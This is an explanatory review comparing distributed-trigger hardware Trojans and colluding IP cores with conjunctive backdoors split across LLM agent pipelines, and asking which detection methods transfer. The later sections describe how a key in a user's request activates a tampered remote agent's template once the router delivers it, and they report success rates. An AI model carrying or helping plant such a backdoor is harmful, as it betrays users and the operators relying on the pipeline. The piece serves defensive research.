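# Hardware Trojans with distributed triggers and conjunctive backdoors across AI agents: which detection methods carry over

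## Chips, agent pipelines and hidden triggers

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to an electronic circuit. Most have a trigger, the condition that activates the Trojan, and a payload, the harmful effect that follows, such as a wrong output or a leaked encryption key. The chip works normally until the trigger condition occurs, so, as *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* (2026) notes, a Trojan may stay dormant through ordinary production tests. Some Trojans have a distributed trigger, which depends on several signals, moments or components, none of which is enough alone.

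In 2025 and 2026, researchers described backdoors structured like distributed-trigger hardware Trojans in systems that combine several AI language models. A conjunctive backdoor activates only when two or more parts of such a system that each look harmless alone are combined. Engineers have worked on the hardware problem for much longer. Hardware security has been gaining ground as a research field since 2005, according to the survey *Information Flow Tracking Methods for Protecting Cyber-Physical Systems against Hardware Trojans* (2023). Some of the resulting detection methods may carry over to language-model systems, but adapting them is difficult. A circuit's trigger consists of ones and zeros on fixed wires, whereas a language-model trigger can be an ordinary phrase, and software chooses which parts to combine for each request.

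### How companies make a chip, and who could tamper with it

A chip begins as a specification, a written list of what it must do. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) sets out the usual steps from there. Designers describe the circuit's behaviour in a hardware description language, which resembles program code. A synthesis tool turns that description into a netlist, a list of the circuit's gates (small circuits that each compute one simple logical function) and the wires, or nets, between them. Another tool places the gates on a grid and routes the wires to produce a layout, which is a file of geometric shapes. The layout goes to a foundry, the factory that makes the chip. Testing and packaging come last.

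Few companies design and manufacture a whole chip themselves. Designers buy IP cores, which are ready-made circuit blocks that each perform one job. According to *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Hardware Trojans Design* (2016), vendors sell these cores either as source code or as a finished netlist (known in the trade as "closed source"). Most design firms also don't own a factory. Trippel and colleagues cite an estimate that a leading-edge foundry would cost $15 billion to $20 billion by 2020, which they consider too expensive even for some governments.

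Each hand-off gives an attacker an opportunity. According to the taxonomy on Trust-Hub, a website that hosts Trojan benchmark circuits, an attacker at the specification stage could make the design less dependable by changing a stated requirement such as temperature. *Contrastive Graph Convolutional Networks for Hardware Trojan Detection* (Muralidhar, Zubair and colleagues, 2022) lists four possible culprits at the design stage: the vendor of a purchased core, an outside firm that does part of the design, a malicious employee, and a compromised design tool. A compromised tool could insert a Trojan even if everyone involved were honest.

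The hand-off to the foundry is exposed too. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who intercepts the layout file, one who breaks into the foundry's file storage, and a single foundry employee with access to the files. Any of them could swap one standard gate for another, and the normal production process would then build the change into the chip. Unlike a software flaw, a Trojan in a manufactured chip cannot be patched.

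Whether testing belongs on this list depends on what counts as "insertion". Trust-Hub includes it, but describes a tester who rigs the tests to hide an existing Trojan. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, limits Trojan insertion to design, integration (when engineers combine their own blocks with purchased ones) and manufacturing. It still calls testing critical, because a compromised test stage would let unchecked chips onto the market.

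Researchers also disagree somewhat about whom to worry about most. Trippel and colleagues treat the foundry as the one untrusted party, and they note that in 2005 the US government called untrusted foundries the most significant weakness in the microelectronics supply chain. Rekhi and colleagues put the designer first. On their scale of threat severity, a designer, an integrator and a manufacturer who all collude score 10. Without the manufacturer the score falls to 8, and without the designer it falls to 6. These scores are the analysts' own judgement, and only their order is meaningful. The reasoning is that a designer knows the circuit well enough to pick a condition that almost never occurs, while a manufacturer has to fit extra hardware into a finished layout, where it is easier to spot. The point about knowledge seems right, but the one about extra hardware is weaker, because the gate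 swaps in Dorschel and colleagues' study add none.

### What the buyer of an IP core can see

A design house that wants a core sends the vendor its requirements, and the vendor returns the core with a specification. The design house then has to decide whether the core does what the specification describes and nothing else. *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* (2018) assumes that the design house has only black-box knowledge of the core, so it can observe inputs and outputs but not the internal workings. There is usually also no golden reference, a version known to be free of Trojans, to compare it with. Muralidhar and colleagues point out that only the vendor can vouch for the core, and the vendor may be the attacker.

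Buyers could in principle demand a full check of a design before they pay. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design has a stated property, would cover part of this check. But the buyer needs the design to run the proof, and a vendor who hands it over before the sale risks theft. *BlindMarket* (2026) tries to resolve this conflict with a scheme for confidential checking. The 2023 survey reports that design houses do not always verify what they buy, because verification takes time and money.

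"Black box" covers different degrees of access, though. Muralidhar and colleagues assume that the defender has the complete netlist but does not know which of its thousands of gates are malicious. The buyer of a finished commercial processor has neither a netlist nor a golden reference, and most detection methods need at least one of the two. *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 report that about 98% of the microelectronic components in defence applications are off-the-shelf parts of this kind.

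### A trigger and a payload in two gates

The smallest useful example, from *AdaTest* (2022), needs only an AND gate and an XOR gate. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. An XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, so a signal that enters alongside a 0 passes through unchanged, and a signal that enters alongside a 1 comes out inverted. Let *a* and *b* be two wires inside the chip and let *y* be the correct output. The Trojan computes

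*t* = *a* AND *b*

output = *y* XOR *t*

The first line is the trigger and the second is the payload. The output flips only when wires *a* and *b* are both 1. In the other three combinations of values, *t* is 0 and the output is correct.

How often that happens depends on the wires. Attackers favour rare nets, wires that seldom take one of their two values in normal operation. Suppose *a* and *b* are each 1 in one clock cycle out of 100, independently. Both are then 1 in one cycle out of 10,000, and a third such wire would make it one in a million. An engineer who watches either wire alone will see it reach 1 fairly often, with no ill effect in 99 cases out of 100.

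This trigger is combinational, meaning it depends on the values of certain signals at one moment. A sequential trigger depends on events over time. *Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives the examples of a counter that reaches a set value and a signal pattern that repeats over a certain period. A sequential trigger needs flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit) to record how much of the sequence has occurred. It is harder to activate in a test because the right input works only after the right earlier events.

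*VeriChat* (2026) works through an example of a Trojan hidden in a purchased core that performs one step of AES, a widely used encryption standard. The Trojan checks for three particular bytes in a particular order, then leaks the secret key through a status-light output over eight clock cycles. Three bytes are 24 bits, so random input has a 1 in 2²⁴ chance, or about 1 in 17 million, of completing the sequence on each valid cycle.

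A finished chip that took in one random byte per cycle at 100 million cycles a second would still hit the sequence about six times a second. Before manufacture, the buyer has a software simulation, which can easily run thousands of times slower. Even when the sequence occurs, someone has to be watching the status light, because the encrypted output might look normal while the key leaks. Both kinds of trigger can also draw their signals from several IP cores, so no single vendor's block contains the whole condition.

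### The parts of an agent pipeline

An AI agent here is a language model that can act by calling tools, such as a search function, a database or a booking service. An agent pipeline is a group of agents that divide a task and pass messages to one another. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes a typical pipeline with a travel example.

Suppose a user asks for a Friday flight to Lisbon and three nights in a hotel near the river. The request goes first to an orchestrator, which Arif and colleagues call the client agent. The orchestrator splits the request into segments, one about the flight and one about the hotel. A router decides which agent receives each segment, sending the first to a flight agent and the second to a hotel agent. Each agent places its own template around the segment. The template is fixed text, such as a description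 of the agent's role and the form its answer should take. The language model reads the template and segment as one prompt, calls a tool if it has one and needs it, and returns an answer. The orchestrator combines the answers into a reply.

In Arif and colleagues' model, the same request is always split into the same segments, but each segment is routed at random, with probabilities that depend on its content. Two parts that come together on one run may therefore miss each other on the next, even for the same request. In a finished chip, the wiring is fixed. The published agent backdoors exploit the point at which a segment and a template are combined.

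The flight agent and the hotel agent may well belong to different companies. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, is an open standard for this case. The A2A Project's *What is A2A?* also uses a trip as its example, with separate agents for flights, hotels, local tours and currency. Under the protocol's design principle of "opaque execution", agents cooperate without showing each other their internal logic, memory or tools, partly to protect intellectual property. According to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026), this leaves the client with a card that lists the other agent's skills, an identifier for the task, and reports on the task's progress. A routing agent reads the listed skills when it chooses where to send work.

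A remote agent closely resembles a purchased IP core, and the commercial motive is similar too. In both cases the seller provides a description and the buyer has to take the inside largely on trust. But a remote agent is more opaque. A core usually arrives as source code or a netlist, which the buyer can keep and study, and it does not change after delivery. A remote agent runs on its owner's servers, where the owner can rewrite the template or replace the model without telling anyone. A finished commercial processor is a closer match in what the buyer can see, although it does not change after the sale.

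### Detection methods and their scores

Three families of hardware detection methods recur in the literature. Logic testing feeds many inputs to a chip or a simulated design to activate the Trojan and catch the wrong output. Side-channel analysis measures physical effects such as power use and delay, usually comparing them with a golden reference to find differences caused by extra circuitry. Netlist review examines the gates and wires without running the circuit, and flags logic that has a suspicious structure or seldom becomes active.

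Attack papers and detection papers report different numbers. Attack papers report the attack success rate, which is the share of test runs in which the backdoor takes effect. Arif and colleagues average it over users' requests and the router's random choices, and they count a run as a success only if the relevant segment reaches the compromised agent and the template there takes effect. A low rate can therefore mean that the backdoor is weak or that the router often sent the segment elsewhere. For example, a backdoor that worked every time the segment reached the compromised agent would still score only 60% if the router sent it there in 60% of runs.

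The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a detector flags. A detector that flags 20 of 1,000 harmless requests has a rate of 2%. If one request in 10,000 is an attack and the detector catches every attack, it will still raise about 200 false alarms for each real one. The number of false alarms also depends on what is being classified. Machine-learning studies of netlists usually label individual gates or signals, so a 1% rate on a design with 100,000 nets leaves an engineer with about 1,000 harmless nets to check by hand.

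Many detectors give each case a score instead of a yes or no, and AUROC measures how well those scores rank attacks above harmless cases. For example, two attacks might score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless cases 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The attack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one attack and one harmless case, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A detector that guesses at random gets about 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. AUROC doesn't account for how rare attacks are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still produce more false alarms than its users can handle.

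Each hardware method receives one of three verdicts. A method *transfers largely unchanged* if the same procedure can be applied to an agent pipeline, with messages in place of signals, and works for the same reason it works on chips. It *transfers in altered form* if the idea still applies but part of the method must be replaced, for example if an exact calculation on a circuit becomes an estimate from samples. It *does not transfer* if it relies on a property of circuits that agent pipelines lack. Every verdict is based on triggers split into separate parts, so catching a message that looks harmful by itself does not count.

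## How a chip Trojan divides its activation condition

Engineers use "distributed" for at least four arrangements. A Trojan's trigger may depend on many wires at once, or on events over many clock cycles. Its gates may lie far apart on the chip, or one IP core may contain the trigger and another the payload. Each arrangement hides something different from an inspector who looks in only one place, so a method that finds one may miss another.

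### Four meanings of "distributed"

The most familiar arrangement spreads the condition over many wires. Muralidhar and colleagues describe the combinational version as a cone of AND and NOT gates with N inputs and one output. Each input wire looks ordinary on its own, but all N lead to the same small group of gates, so someone with the netlist can find the whole condition in one place.

A sequential trigger spreads its condition over many clock cycles, so a snapshot of the chip's signals shows at most one step of the sequence. However, the flip-flops that track the sequence are always in the netlist. Muralidhar and colleagues consider combinational and sequential triggers the basis of nearly all published triggers.

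A Trojan's gates can sit side by side or be scattered to opposite corners of the chip without changing how they are connected. Someone who photographs or measures one region of a scattered Trojan finds only a few stray gates, whereas a compact Trojan would appear as a cluster. Scattering doesn't hinder a netlist review, because a netlist doesn't record positions.

A Trojan split between IP cores is harder for a reviewer to find, since the complete netlist of one core contains only half of it. One core sends a signal that is harmless by itself, and the other contains logic that responds to an input that may not be in its specification. A buyer who checks each core against its own specification could reasonably accept both. Only the company that joins the cores can see the whole Trojan, and only if it examines them together.

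### Trigger condition and trigger signal

"Many wires" could describe either the trigger condition or the trigger signal, which Haider, Jin and van Dijk distinguish in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Hardware Trojans Design*. The condition is the event that activates the Trojan, such as certain wires taking certain values. The signal is the wire, or group of wires, that the trigger circuitry uses to switch on the payload. In the two-gate Trojan described earlier, the condition is that *a* and *b* are both 1, and the signal is the single wire *t*.

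A condition over 64 wires can produce its result on a single wire. That wire helps the defender because it keeps the same value while the Trojan is dormant, whereas most useful wires change. Muralidhar and colleagues' combinational trigger always has such a wire because it has a single output.

Haider and colleagues' classification measures this with a number they call the trigger signal dimension, *d*. They describe a Trojan by a set *T* of trigger states. Each state is a particular value on a particular group of wires, and the Trojan always passes through one of these states before it misbehaves. The dimension is the size of the largest group:

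*d*(*T*) = the maximum of |*Trig*| over all states *Trig* in *T*

Here |*Trig*| is the number of wires in the state, so *d* is the number of wires a defender has to read together to recognise that the Trojan has activated. In the two-gate example, *d* is 1. If *d* is 2, both wires may switch constantly in normal use, and only one joint value of the pair indicates that the Trojan has activated.

The search grows quickly with the number of wires in the trigger. A design with 10,000 wires has about 50 million pairs to check and about 167 billion triples. Each group of *d* wires also has 2^*d* possible joint values, only one of which corresponds to the trigger.

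Three more numbers complete the classification. The payload propagation delay, *t*, is the maximum number of clock cycles between a trigger state and its effect at the output. The implicit behaviour factor, *α*, is the probability that an activated Trojan produces output indistinguishable from the correct output. For instance, a payload that forces an output to 0 has no visible effect when the correct value is already 0. If the correct value is 0 half the time, *α* is 0.5. A Trojan with a very high *α* is hard to detect but of little use to the attacker, because it seldom changes the output.

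The last number, locality or *l*, is the largest distance between any two wires of the trigger signal:

*l*(*T*) = the maximum of dist(*Trig*[*i*], *Trig*[*j*]) over all states *Trig* in *T* and all pairs of wires *i*, *j* in the state

The distance is the number of gates or flip-flops on the shortest path between the wires, so it is only loosely related to how far apart the parts lie on the chip. Haider and colleagues argue that these wires tend to be close together, because they have to meet in some common logic to have an effect. If each wire in the 10,000-wire design had only 50 others within range, a defender would have to check 250,000 pairs instead of 50 million.

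A single Trojan can have several valid sets *T*, each with its own four numbers. If a counter activates the Trojan, the final count is a trigger state with *t* = 0, and the count five cycles earlier is also a trigger state, with *t* = 5. A defender can use whichever set is easiest to test for.

Haider and colleagues applied the scheme to the Trust-Hub benchmarks. The roughly forty Trojans that fitted their class all had *d* = 1, with delays of 0 to 8 cycles and estimates of *α* from almost zero to 0.99. Detecting all of them is therefore no evidence that a detector can find Trojans with a trigger signal of two or more wires. The classification leaves out many other Trust-Hub circuits, including AES Trojans that leak through side channels and Trojans in processors whose specifications allow some freedom in timing.

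A later dispute shows how easily people misread *d*. Bhardwaj and Roy had described a Trojan that leaks an encryption key in random-looking output, and argued that its four numbers were extremely large. Haider, Jin and van Dijk (2018) replied in *Comments on "Defeating HaTCh"* that its *d* was very likely 1, because a single selection wire shows whether the Trojan is active. *d* depends on how many wires reveal the activation, so hiding the leaked data more elaborately doesn't change it.

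The reply also restates the limits of the class, and therefore of HaTCh, the detector built on it. The Trojan must have a trigger, be in the design before manufacture and act through the standard outputs. The core must be deterministic, with a specification that exactly predicts its output. Agent pipelines fail this last condition, because a language model can answer the same request differently each time and no specification predicts the words. HaTCh's guarantees therefore don't extend to them. The idea behind *d* is still useful for asking how many messages a monitor must read together to recognise an attack.

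### IP cores that collude

A system-on-chip combines a processor, memory and other blocks on one chip, often with IP cores from several vendors. Engineers say two cores "collude" when a vendor has put matching parts of a Trojan in both. Such collusion is the closest hardware counterpart to a backdoor divided between agents, because each part arrives in a separate product with a legitimate function.

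*High-Level Approaches to Hardware Security* (Karri, 2019) gives the example of a chip in a camera that watches a building entrance. The processor turns the camera's output into video frames, an encryption block encrypts them, and a serial port sends them to a control room. The timer and the controller for the bus, the shared wires that connect the blocks, come from the same malicious vendor. Normally the timer only signals the bus controller when a period has ended. On the attacker's cue, the timer also sends a trigger, the bus controller disconnects the bus, and the chip's output freezes while someone walks into the building.

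Neither core looks very suspicious alone. The timer still keeps time, and it cannot itself stop the video. Testing the bus controller with only legitimate timer messages would never activate the payload.

In this example's threat model, the company that integrates the cores is trusted and the vendors are not. In *Designing Energy-Efficient MPSoC with Untrustworthy 3PIP Cores*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2020) say that a malicious core may produce either a wrong result or an additional output that triggers a Trojan in another core from the same vendor, over a channel that the design does not provide for. The defender works in the design house, knows which tasks pass data to which others, and decides which core performs each task.

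Karri counts the opportunities for collusion in several small benchmark programs. A filter with 63 operations has 30 links where one operation passes data directly to another, and 15 pairs of operations that could collude because both feed a third. An image-processing program with 391 operations has 670 such links and 536 such pairs. Inspecting all of these by hand would be slow even in circuits much smaller than a commercial chip.

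### Buying from several vendors

The main defence uses design rules instead of inspection. High-level synthesis software turns a program-like description into a circuit, deciding in which clock cycle each operation happens and which hardware component performs it. Because the software already makes these assignments, a designer can also give it rules about vendors. *High-level synthesis for security and trust* (Rajendran, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) proposed such rules, and *Building trustworthy systems using untrusted components* (Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2016) developed them around duplication, diversity and isolation.

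Duplication, an ordinary form of fault protection, performs each operation twice and compares the results. This works well against random faults because two copies of a multiplier seldom fail in the same way at the same moment. But it misses a Trojan present in both copies, since they receive the same inputs, activate together, and give the same wrong answer. Karri sums this up as "Reliability ≠ Security". The remedy is to buy the second multiplier from a different supplier.

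Two more rules address collusion. An operation and the one that receives its result must use components from different vendors. When several operations feed the same one, at least one of them must use a component from a different vendor than the rest, so that no vendor controls all the inputs.

Together the rules determine how many vendors a design needs. Suppose operations P and Q both feed operation R. R can't share a vendor with P or Q, and P and Q can't share one because they are the only inputs to R, so the three operations need three vendors. The duplicates need no fourth vendor, because if A, B and C supply the components for P, Q and R, then B, C and A can supply the copies. Karri's worked example, an eleven-operation program for solving a differential equation, also needs three. For larger designs this becomes a graph-colouring problem. Sun and colleagues link any two cores that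 must not share a vendor, then look for the fewest colours that give linked cores different colours, with each colour standing for one vendor.

The vendor rules can stop an undetected Trojan. Every authorised message goes to a core from a different vendor, so a trigger hidden in one reaches a core without the matching payload and has no effect. *Shielding Heterogeneous MPSoCs From Untrustworthy 3PIPs Through Security-Driven Task Scheduling* (Liu, Rajendran and colleagues, 2014) describes this as muting the Trojan's effects. Two cores from the same vendor could still exchange messages over a route that the schedule does not use, but a monitor can flag any traffic there.

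A mismatch between two results shows that one is wrong but not which one. *High-level synthesis for run-time hardware Trojan detection and recovery* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2014) therefore adds design rules for fast recovery after the chip detects a Trojan, again using cores from different vendors.

### What vendor diversity costs

The clearest figure for delay comes from Liu and colleagues, who applied the rules to whole tasks on chips with several processors. They met the security constraints with at most four vendors and no extra cores, but the schedule became 81% longer. Every task ran twice, yet the schedule less than doubled, presumably because some of the duplicates ran when a core would otherwise have been idle.

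Other studies measure overhead differently, which makes them hard to compare. Cui and colleagues count the number of different IP cores in the design, which is sensible if licences are the main expense. Sun and colleagues report schedules that take no longer than those from earlier scheduling methods and use a third of the energy, but this comparison doesn't show how much energy the protection itself consumes.

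*Low Cost Security Aware High Level Synthesis Methodology* (Sengupta, Bhadauria and Mohanty, 2017) lists what takes up the extra area in a protected design. Besides the components from both vendors, the design needs a comparator, buffers to hold results until the comparison, and switches that direct data to the right component. In the paper's delay model, each step of the schedule lasts as long as its slowest operation in either copy, so slow components from one vendor can delay the whole chip.

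They report an 82.4% lower cost than a recent approach, but "cost" here is a score:

cost = ½ × (*A* − *A*_limit) / *A*_max + ½ × (*L* − *L*_limit) / *L*_max

*A* is the area and *L* is the delay. The user sets the limits, and the maximum values come from the largest and slowest protected designs under consideration. A percentage change in this score is a poor measure of the change in the chip's area and delay. If both fractions fell from 0.10 to 0.018, the score would drop by 82%, but area and delay would each fall by only about 8% of their maximum. A companion paper by the same team, *TL-HLS* (2017), reports an average cost reduction of about 12% compared with a recent approach.

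### When vendor diversity fails

The scheme depends on vendors acting independently. Sun and colleagues explicitly assume that vendors do not collude, so any Trojans they insert will differ. Two vendors who cooperate would defeat the scheme. So could two honest vendors who use the same compromised design tool, which Muralidhar and colleagues list as one source of Trojans. Buying from different companies is therefore only indirect evidence of different origins.

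A designer may also have too few vendors to choose from, or too little money to buy from them all. Yao, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *SS3*, note the significant design cost of buying cores from various vendors, and they build their scheduling method around a vendor constraint. *Security-Aware Task Scheduling Using Untrusted Components in High-Level Synthesis* accepts that some designs will break the rules under such a constraint and tries to minimise the violations. Each violation leaves a pair of cores through which one vendor could operate a split Trojan. A vendor who sells a core before the schedule exists can't choose which pairs remain, but it could put matching parts in all its products in the hope that some end up paired.

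Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) point out in *Security-Driven Task Scheduling for Multiprocessor System-on-Chips with Performance Constraints* that a design that follows the earlier constraints can still allow secret communication, and they add another type of constraint to prevent this. Their algorithm then shortens the schedule but allows a small number of violations.

Comparison catches only Trojans that change a result. Both papers by Sengupta and colleagues exclude Trojans that steal data. The AES core that leaks its key through a status light would pass if the chip compared only the encrypted output, because the encryption is correct. Comparing the status lights as well would help, but it would still miss a leak through power consumption.

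### Laboratory results and real chips

The evidence on colluding cores comes from research designs. Karri's counts are for benchmark programs, the camera chip is an illustration, and Sun and colleagues ran simulations on synthetic and real application workloads. These experiments can measure how long a protected schedule is, but not how often vendors plant matching Trojans.

Few hardware backdoors of any kind have been documented outside the laboratory. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Hardware Trojans Design* cites Skorobogatov and Woods, who reported a backdoor in a military-grade chip in 2012. That backdoor was in a single chip, not split across several vendors' cores. Haider and colleagues also write that malicious designs "have also been deployed and detected" in wireless devices. But the work they cite for this, by Y. Liu, Jin and Makris, has "silicon demonstration" in its title,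 which suggests an experiment rather than an attack discovered in use. Trojans split between purchased cores are thus a well-analysed possibility, but this literature contains no confirmed real-world example.

### Agents that share a base model

Many agents from different companies run on the same underlying language model. Whether they count as different vendors depends on where the backdoor is. If it is in the model, they count as one vendor, and Karri's objection to duplicate multipliers applies because both agents may give the same wrong answer to the trigger. If the malicious part is in one company's template, an agent with another company's template lacks it, even if both run on the same model. The two agents' answers should then differ, and comparing them could reveal the attack.

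The vendor rule therefore has to apply separately to an agent's model, template and tools. Compliance is harder to check than the origin of an IP core, because a remote agent's owner can conceal the model or replace it with one that another agent already uses.

The comparison step also has to change, because two multipliers should give identical bits, but two honest agents may recommend the same hotel in different words, or different hotels for equally good reasons. Comparing the actions they propose, such as the booking and the price, would be more reliable than comparing their sentences, but honest disagreements would still cause false alarms. The rules against neighbouring components from one vendor would also be harder to apply. Sun and colleagues' designer knows in advance which tasks exchange data, while a router in an agent pipeline may choose a new combination for every request and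 would have to apply the rules each time.

Duplication with vendor diversity *transfers in altered form*. It works for the same reason in both settings, because an attacker who controls one source cannot easily make an independent source give the same wrong answer. But with agents, the exact comparison becomes a judgement about meaning or actions, and "vendor" has to mean the origin of every layer that could contain part of the backdoor.

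## How a backdoor is divided between agents

An attacker can divide an agent backdoor by splitting its trigger or its payload. With a split trigger, the backdoor activates only when harmless-looking parts are combined. For example, a phrase in a user's request and a line in an agent's template may each do nothing until one model reads them together. A split payload consists of fragments of the harmful object itself, such as a program, that are joined later.

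Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Shadows*, scattered fragments of a payload across a group of agents and joined them after the task, with success rates above 95%. Like a split trigger, a split payload needs all its parts. In *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a program outside the agents must recover all four fragments. But the fragments leave traces, and once they are joined, a scanner in the right place could examine the whole payload. The parts of a split trigger come together in the text that one model reads, but they never form a harmful object, and a human reader might find nothing malicious in that text. Detectors for split payloads therefore don't necessarily work on split triggers.

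### Earlier triggers with several parts

Triggers with several parts are older than attacks on agent pipelines. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025) describes backdoors in single models that activate only when all the trigger keys are present. *Chain-of-Trigger* (2025) spreads the trigger across one agent's steps in a fixed order, much like a sequential trigger on a chip.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives a general form for all of these. It defines a trigger as a function

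*T*(*x*, *e*, *m*, *h*)

that equals 1 when the system should misbehave and 0 otherwise. Here *x* is the current input, *e* is the environment (for example, retrieved documents and tool descriptions), *m* is stored memory and *h* is the harness, the software and settings around the model. A trigger may depend on any combination of them. It need not contain a strange string, since two or three ordinary terms from the same subject can be enough.

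In Arif, Lou and Zheng's attack, *T* depends on *x* and *h*. One part of the trigger is in the user's request and the other is in the template of an agent that may belong to another company. The attack works only if a router brings the two parts together.

### The activation condition

Arif and colleagues presented the attack in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The attacker places a key, a harmless-looking piece of text, in one segment of the request, and has already tampered with the template of exactly one remote agent. The attacker does not alter the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), the orchestrator or the router. The backdoor activates under this condition:

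activation = (a segment contains the key) AND (the router sends that segment to the compromised agent) AND (that agent's template contains the attacker's text)

Suppose the traveller who wants to visit Lisbon also asks for a loyalty-points balance, and that segment contains the key. All three terms are true if the router sends the segment to a compromised account agent. If it goes to any other agent, the key is just a few odd words in the request and has no effect.

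The two-gate chip Trojan had the same logic, but its wires *a* and *b* led permanently to one gate. In the pipeline, the middle term is a matter of chance, and the model may also fail to follow the template when the key does arrive. The success rate is therefore a product of two probabilities:

success rate = P(the segment reaches the compromised agent) × P(the template takes effect, given that the segment arrives)

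Arif and colleagues assume an attacker who has compromised an agent and also fully controls the user's input. Such an attacker could presumably do harm without a key, so the key's main use is to keep the template dormant while other people test or use the agent. Attackers put triggers in hardware Trojans for the same reason. Their threat model does not cover an attacker who has tampered with an agent but cannot influence what its users type.

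### Three layouts and four test regimes

The experiments use three layouts. In a star, the orchestrator sends every segment directly to a remote agent. In a chain, the agents process segments one after another. The third layout is a directed acyclic graph, a network in which paths can branch and rejoin but never loop back.

Arif and colleagues ran 50 episodes for each configuration. They drew the agents in each episode from a pool of 20 role descriptions and compromised one agent. The main experiments used three small open models, Gemma-2B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B.

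The four test regimes are "clean", which has neither the key nor the malicious template, "key only", "template only", and "both". They match the four rows of the truth table for a two-input AND gate. A conjunctive backdoor should succeed often in the "both" regime and almost never in the other three. Without the "key only" and "template only" tests, a high success rate could mean that the template misbehaves whatever the user types.

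### Success before and after optimisation

Arif and colleagues report these success rates for the "both" regime. Each entry gives the mean across the three layouts, with the lowest and highest in brackets. "After" means after the researchers tuned the attack using a mathematical model of the pipeline.

| Model | Before optimisation | After optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.23 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.60 (0.40 to 1.00) |
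| Mistral-7B | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.60 (0.40 to 1.00) |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.33 (0.20 to 0.40) | 0.65 (0.30 to 1.00) |

Mean success roughly doubled, from 0.23–0.33 to 0.60–0.65, but success still varied widely between layouts. Every model reached 1.00 in at least one layout but only 0.30 or 0.40 in its worst. With 50 runs, a rate of 0.40 has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so small differences between layouts could be due to chance.

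It is hard to say which layout is most exposed. According to an appendix to the paper, stars often show high success before optimisation, while chains and branching networks suppress it. But the three models' results average 0.27 for the star and 0.30 for each of the other layouts. The paper's routing formula also has no term for layout, so it is unclear how a chain changes the chance that the key arrives.

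Arif and colleagues repeated the test on a larger open model, Llama-4-Scout-17B, and on OpenAI's closed model GPT-5-mini. Success reached 0.69 on Llama-4-Scout-17B and 0.73 on GPT-5-mini, and did not exceed 0.05 in any of the other three regimes. The attack therefore works on more than just the smallest models.

### Whether the template stays dormant

The paper says that optimisation keeps false activations near zero when either part is missing, but some of its detailed results are much higher. After full optimisation, false activation rates with only the template present include 0.4 for Gemma-2B, 0.5 for Mistral-7B and 0.2 for LLaMA3-8B. In a separate check in the appendix, the averages are only 0.03 to 0.04.

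If the template activates in 40% of runs without the key, a defender who sends five ordinary requests has a 92% chance of exposing the backdoor (1 − 0.6⁵). At a rate of 3%, the chance is 14%. A backdoor with the 40% rate is barely conjunctive, because the key makes activation more likely but is not required for it.

The paper's two definitions of activation may cause part of the confusion. In the main text, a run counts as activated if the compromised agent's output contains a reserved marker. An appendix also requires the key to be present and to have reached that agent. Under the appendix's rule, every template-only rate would be zero by definition, because those runs have no key. The reported rates are above zero, so they must come from some other rule, presumably the marker alone. The appendix also reports key-only rates of 0.04 to 0.05, which is odd because a model has no obvious reason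 to print a reserved marker when there is no malicious template in the pipeline.

*SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) studies federated learning, in which many devices jointly train one model by sending in updates. Attackers on several devices can each train the model on one piece of a trigger. The paper's definition of "necessary composition" is a useful yardstick. A backdoor meets it if the full trigger succeeds at a rate of at least *τ* and every incomplete set of pieces succeeds at a rate of at most *ε*. The experiments use *τ* = 0.8 and *ε* = 0.2.

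By that standard, template-only rates of 0.4 and 0.5 fail, and 0.2 is at the limit. The appendix's rates of 0.03 to 0.04 would pass easily. Mean success in the "both" regime falls short of 0.8 in either case. But this is a harsh test, because the router causes some failures, and Lian and colleagues' image classifiers have no router. A fairer test would count only runs in which the key reached the compromised agent.

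The same study gives a reason to test parts separately. Lian and colleagues trained 60 models on split triggers, and 43 learned the backdoor. None of those 43 needed all the pieces. The best single piece had a median success rate 86% as high as the full trigger's, so the training had mostly produced several triggers that each partly worked. The result can't be applied directly to templates, because these triggers were patches of pixels in images and the attackers took part in training, which Arif and colleagues' attacker does not. But it shows that a neural network trained on a split trigger may not require all the parts. Lian and colleagues also looked at fifteen papers that used a well-known split-trigger attack as a baseline, and none had tested the pieces alone. Arif and colleagues did, which is why the discrepancy in their results is visible.

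### Routing bias is an assumption

Much of the reported success depends on a number called the routing bias, *ρ*. In Arif and colleagues' simulation, an account-related segment that contains the key reaches the compromised agent with probability

P = *α* + *ρ*, up to a maximum of 1

where *α* is the chance that any account-related segment goes there. Without the key, the probability is just *α*. A positive *ρ* thus means that the key attracts the router to the compromised agent.

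GPT-5-mini's success rates were 0.22, 0.51 and 0.73 with *ρ* set to 0, 0.4 and 0.8. An *α* of 0.3 and a template that takes effect 73% of the time would reproduce all three figures. If those values are right, the simulated router delivered the key on every run when *ρ* was 0.8, and the rise from 0.22 to 0.73 came entirely from the routing assumption. Llama-4-Scout's rates of 0.19, 0.47 and 0.69 follow nearly the same pattern.

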